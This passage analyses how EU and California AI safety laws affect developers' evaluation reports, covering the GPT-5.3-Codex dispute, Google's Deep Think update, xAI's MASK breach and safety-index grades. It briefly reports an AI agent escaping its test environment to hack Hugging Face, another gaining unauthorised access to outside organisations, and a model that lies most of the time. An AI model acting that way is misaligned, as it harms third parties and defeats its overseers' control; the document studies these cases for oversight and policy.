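On July 31, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The first formal requests for information followed on August 24. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

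Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Most of the companies therefore probably did not have to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen did not name the developers that received the safety questions. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

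In one group of questions, the Commission asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. A signatory's Model Report should already describe the access its testers had, so the answers could help officials check the reports they hold. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October concerned models that had misbehaved during testing. Constantin describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On October 9, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

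Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is legally unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. For evaluation reports, this should matter mainly before release. Once a signatory puts the model on the market, the Code requires it to report all the relevant results, including any alarming behaviour in tests. A research exemption would therefore only delay disclosure to the AI Office, although it could prevent disclosure altogether if the company never released the model.

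Only requests have been reported so far, with no fines or findings that a company broke the rules, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Office will read phrases such as "all results".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California's law had its first public test in early February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, along with a system card. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. The rating meant OpenAI considered the model capable enough to facilitate significant harm through hacking, especially if people automated it or used it at scale.

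The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides. For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework required safeguards against misalignment, which should stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards.

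OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if its high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

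Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, Gallagher reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

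The other criticism concerned the evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result makes OpenAI's conclusion depend heavily on where the company set its danger threshold and how well its tests measured long-range autonomy. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, because a model can beat its rivals and still fall short of the threshold.

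The only official response Nolan reports came from the California attorney general's office. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The dispute therefore produced no public ruling for other companies to follow. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model's release.

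### A broken framework and an incomplete report

The Midas Project's main complaint was that OpenAI had broken its framework. California's law treats this as a separate violation from omitting a required summary from a report, so a developer could commit either one without the other. For example, a complete report could reveal that the developer broke its framework.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case looks more like a broken promise that OpenAI disclosed than selective disclosure in the usual sense. According to Gallagher, the system card's introduction said OpenAI was "activating associated safeguards", while page 29 acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The card therefore gave critics much of the evidence they needed.

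The introduction might still have been misleading, since most readers will see its opening claim and far fewer will reach the qualification on page 29. An attorney general could argue that the claim gave a false impression of OpenAI's compliance with its framework, which the law also forbids. OpenAI could reply that the card as a whole was accurate and that it had interpreted its framework reasonably and in good faith. But the law's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so if a court rejected OpenAI's interpretation, its good faith would not clearly excuse the missing safeguards.

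The court would first have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote for its own use. If ambiguity worked in a developer's favour, developers would have a reason to write unclear frameworks. A better rule would hold a company to the interpretation an informed reader would have reached before the release. OpenAI published its explanation in the system card, which came out with the model, so readers could not have used it earlier.

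### Late and missing reports

Google's February 12, 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning tasks, raised the opposite problem. According to Gallagher, the mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and a score 2.7 times as high seems to qualify.

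The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google's further tests had shown that the model was "safe to launch". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

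Google's legal position depends on which model Deep Think ran on. If it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, California required a transparency report by February 12, and the model card was seven days late. If it ran on Gemini 3 Pro and worked longer on each problem, Google had probably not modified the model in the legal sense. Google could also argue that a test of abstract puzzles reveals little about weapons or hacking, and its current framework requires a new assessment only if the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. The published facts do not settle the matter, because only Google knows which model its customers were using.

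The additional evaluations raise more concern about selective disclosure. Google told a watchdog that the tests had confirmed the model was safe, but its reply included no scores. If no report was due, Google could lawfully keep the results private. The results may have been entirely reassuring, but a company with one borderline result could have given the same answer.

xAI's case dates from before California's law applied. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It finished a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher explains that this version forbade xAI to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they know to be false. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI justified the release on the grounds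 that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply.

The justification is weak if the framework made no exception for coding models. A coding agent that misleads its users may also be more dangerous than a chatbot that does, because it can change software as well as write text. But this was a breach of the framework, not a hidden result, since the critics based their complaint on a score they could see.

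xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit. A report on such a result should state the uncertainty. Even if the test had 1,000 questions, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so a score of 49 would not establish that the true rate was below 50.

| Release | Release date | Safety document | What critics allege |
|---|---|---|---|
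| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Fuller framework one week earlier | Breach of the framework, before California's law applied |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February 2026 | System card at release | Breach of the framework |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 12, 2026 | Model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later | Missing or late report |

The accusations all come from the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules and chose the cases. They show the kinds of failure that can occur but not how common those failures are. The group compares public frameworks with public releases. This method is much better at finding broken promises than missing results, and it would not detect that a developer had omitted an alarming score.

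### Anthropic's thinner framework

A developer can also avoid breaches by promising less. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's law took effect, contains much less than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because, in her view, the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

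If Anthropic promises a test only in its voluntary policy, it may not have to summarise the result in a California transparency report. Anthropic publishes a good deal about such tests anyway, and the Future of Life Institute rates it highest of any company for sharing information. However, future management could stop publishing this information without clearly breaking the law.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account is still some of the best available evidence on why developers might report selectively, because he helped write a company's own rules.

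Karnofsky's account also complicates the case for strict frameworks. If crossing a threshold has no consequences, a company loses little by reporting the result honestly, but the threshold protects nobody. Strict consequences make the threshold useful, but they also mean the company loses more by reporting honestly. Outside testing would reduce this conflict, because the testers would lose nothing if the model crossed the threshold.

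The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive detail may be a strength. Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators should not write technical standards, but thinks companies should not write their own either.

### How the main developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the broadest recent comparison of developers' safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

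The table gives the results most relevant to evaluation reports for the five largest US developers in the index and for Mistral. In the overall scores, an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Signed the EU safety chapter | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B– | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B– |
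| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B– |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C– | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D– | D | D |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | D– |

Meta refused to sign the Code but scored higher than two companies that signed it, so a signature is a poor guide to how much a company publishes. It could still reliably indicate what the AI Office receives, which the experts could not see.

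The grades for risk assessment come closest to measuring the quality of evaluation reports. Their six indicators cover tests for dangerous capabilities, the disclosure of elicitation methods, human uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find safety flaws. The institute praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming (deliberate deception by a model in pursuit of its own aims), and OpenAI for a broad set of evaluations and varied outside testing. It found that xAI had published no data on its models' ability to do AI research, and no procedure linking the crossing of a threshold to its release decisions.

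None of the three leading companies scored above a C+ for risk assessment, although all three publish the kind of document that California accepts as a transparency report. The experts graded against absolute standards, and California requires only summaries, so a report could meet the legal minimum and still earn a mediocre grade. The institute gave the experts the relevant parts of the EU Code and the three state laws as background but did not ask them to judge compliance.

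The index cannot show whether individual reports are complete. None of its indicators specifically covers statistical uncertainty or the number of times a developer ran each test. It also has no separate indicator for results without safeguards, although an expert could consider them when judging elicitation. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, so a company that hid a bad result might receive a higher grade than one that published it. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

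After the institute had collected its evidence, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra that includes both refusal-adjusted and helpful-only scores. The card shows that a detailed public report is possible.

### Reports before and after the laws

The previous edition of the index dates from winter 2025, just before California's law took effect, so the two editions allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Among the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's overall grade rose. Grades for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not change, and grades for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

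The lower grades don't show that California's law made reports worse. The new indicators are unrelated to evaluation reports, the panel gained a member, and experts may expect more from companies as their models become more dangerous. Some of the changes are small. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, and a C+ normally starts at 2.3.

The three Chinese companies are a crude comparison group because none has signed the EU Code or published a safety framework. One of their grades stayed the same and two fell. Among the five US companies, one grade rose, two stayed the same and two fell. If the laws had greatly improved safety practices within a few months, the US companies' lead would probably have grown more. But the index covers many subjects besides reporting, and with only eight companies it could easily miss a modest improvement.

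The Code's drafters were mostly building on what developers already did. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety section with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They were not judging legal compliance, and a relevant passage may fall far short of what a measure requires. For example, a company that mentioned outside testing might not have given the testers much time.

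The same is true in the United States, where CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A law that copies what leading companies already do will not change their reports much. It should have more effect on developers that were publishing little, and on leading companies that might otherwise have stopped publishing.

Researchers could measure the effect of California's law more directly by scoring 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the STREAM criteria, as Reed and colleagues did for the same companies before the law applied. The comparison would show whether the companies had started to disclose more about uncertainty, elicitation and human baselines, although STREAM itself might have encouraged any improvement.

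### What the laws have changed

The laws have most clearly affected safety frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have documents that serve as their frameworks for California. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The timing suggests that the laws contributed, although companies had also promised such documents at the 2024 Seoul summit. Some of these frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

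The laws probably had much less to do with system cards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published them before any of the laws applied, and OpenAI's report on o1 had already compared results with and without safeguards. The most informative parts of the GPT-6 Astra card also go beyond what California requires. The law may have made it harder for these companies to stop publishing, but nobody can know which reports they would have withheld without it.

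California's law has also given critics a legal argument against developers, even though it requires little of them. When xAI broke its own limit in August 2025, the Midas Project could accuse it only of ignoring a voluntary promise. Six months later, the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and OpenAI had to defend its compliance in public. As the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law, a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and follow it or change it openly.

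In the EU, the AI Office no longer has to rely on what companies volunteer, and it has sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The public has not seen the answers, so it cannot judge whether they contained anything the companies would have preferred to leave out.

It is harder to say whether the laws have also made companies promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. A company that is legally required to follow its framework has a reason to remove strict promises from it. But Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, not in the document it wrote for California, so the legal requirement does not explain Anthropic's change well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's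 chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

Regulators could still discourage this retreat. Some clauses let a company accept more risk because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If the Office applies that view when it reads Model Reports, signatories will need to cite more than a competitor's release to justify accepting more risk.
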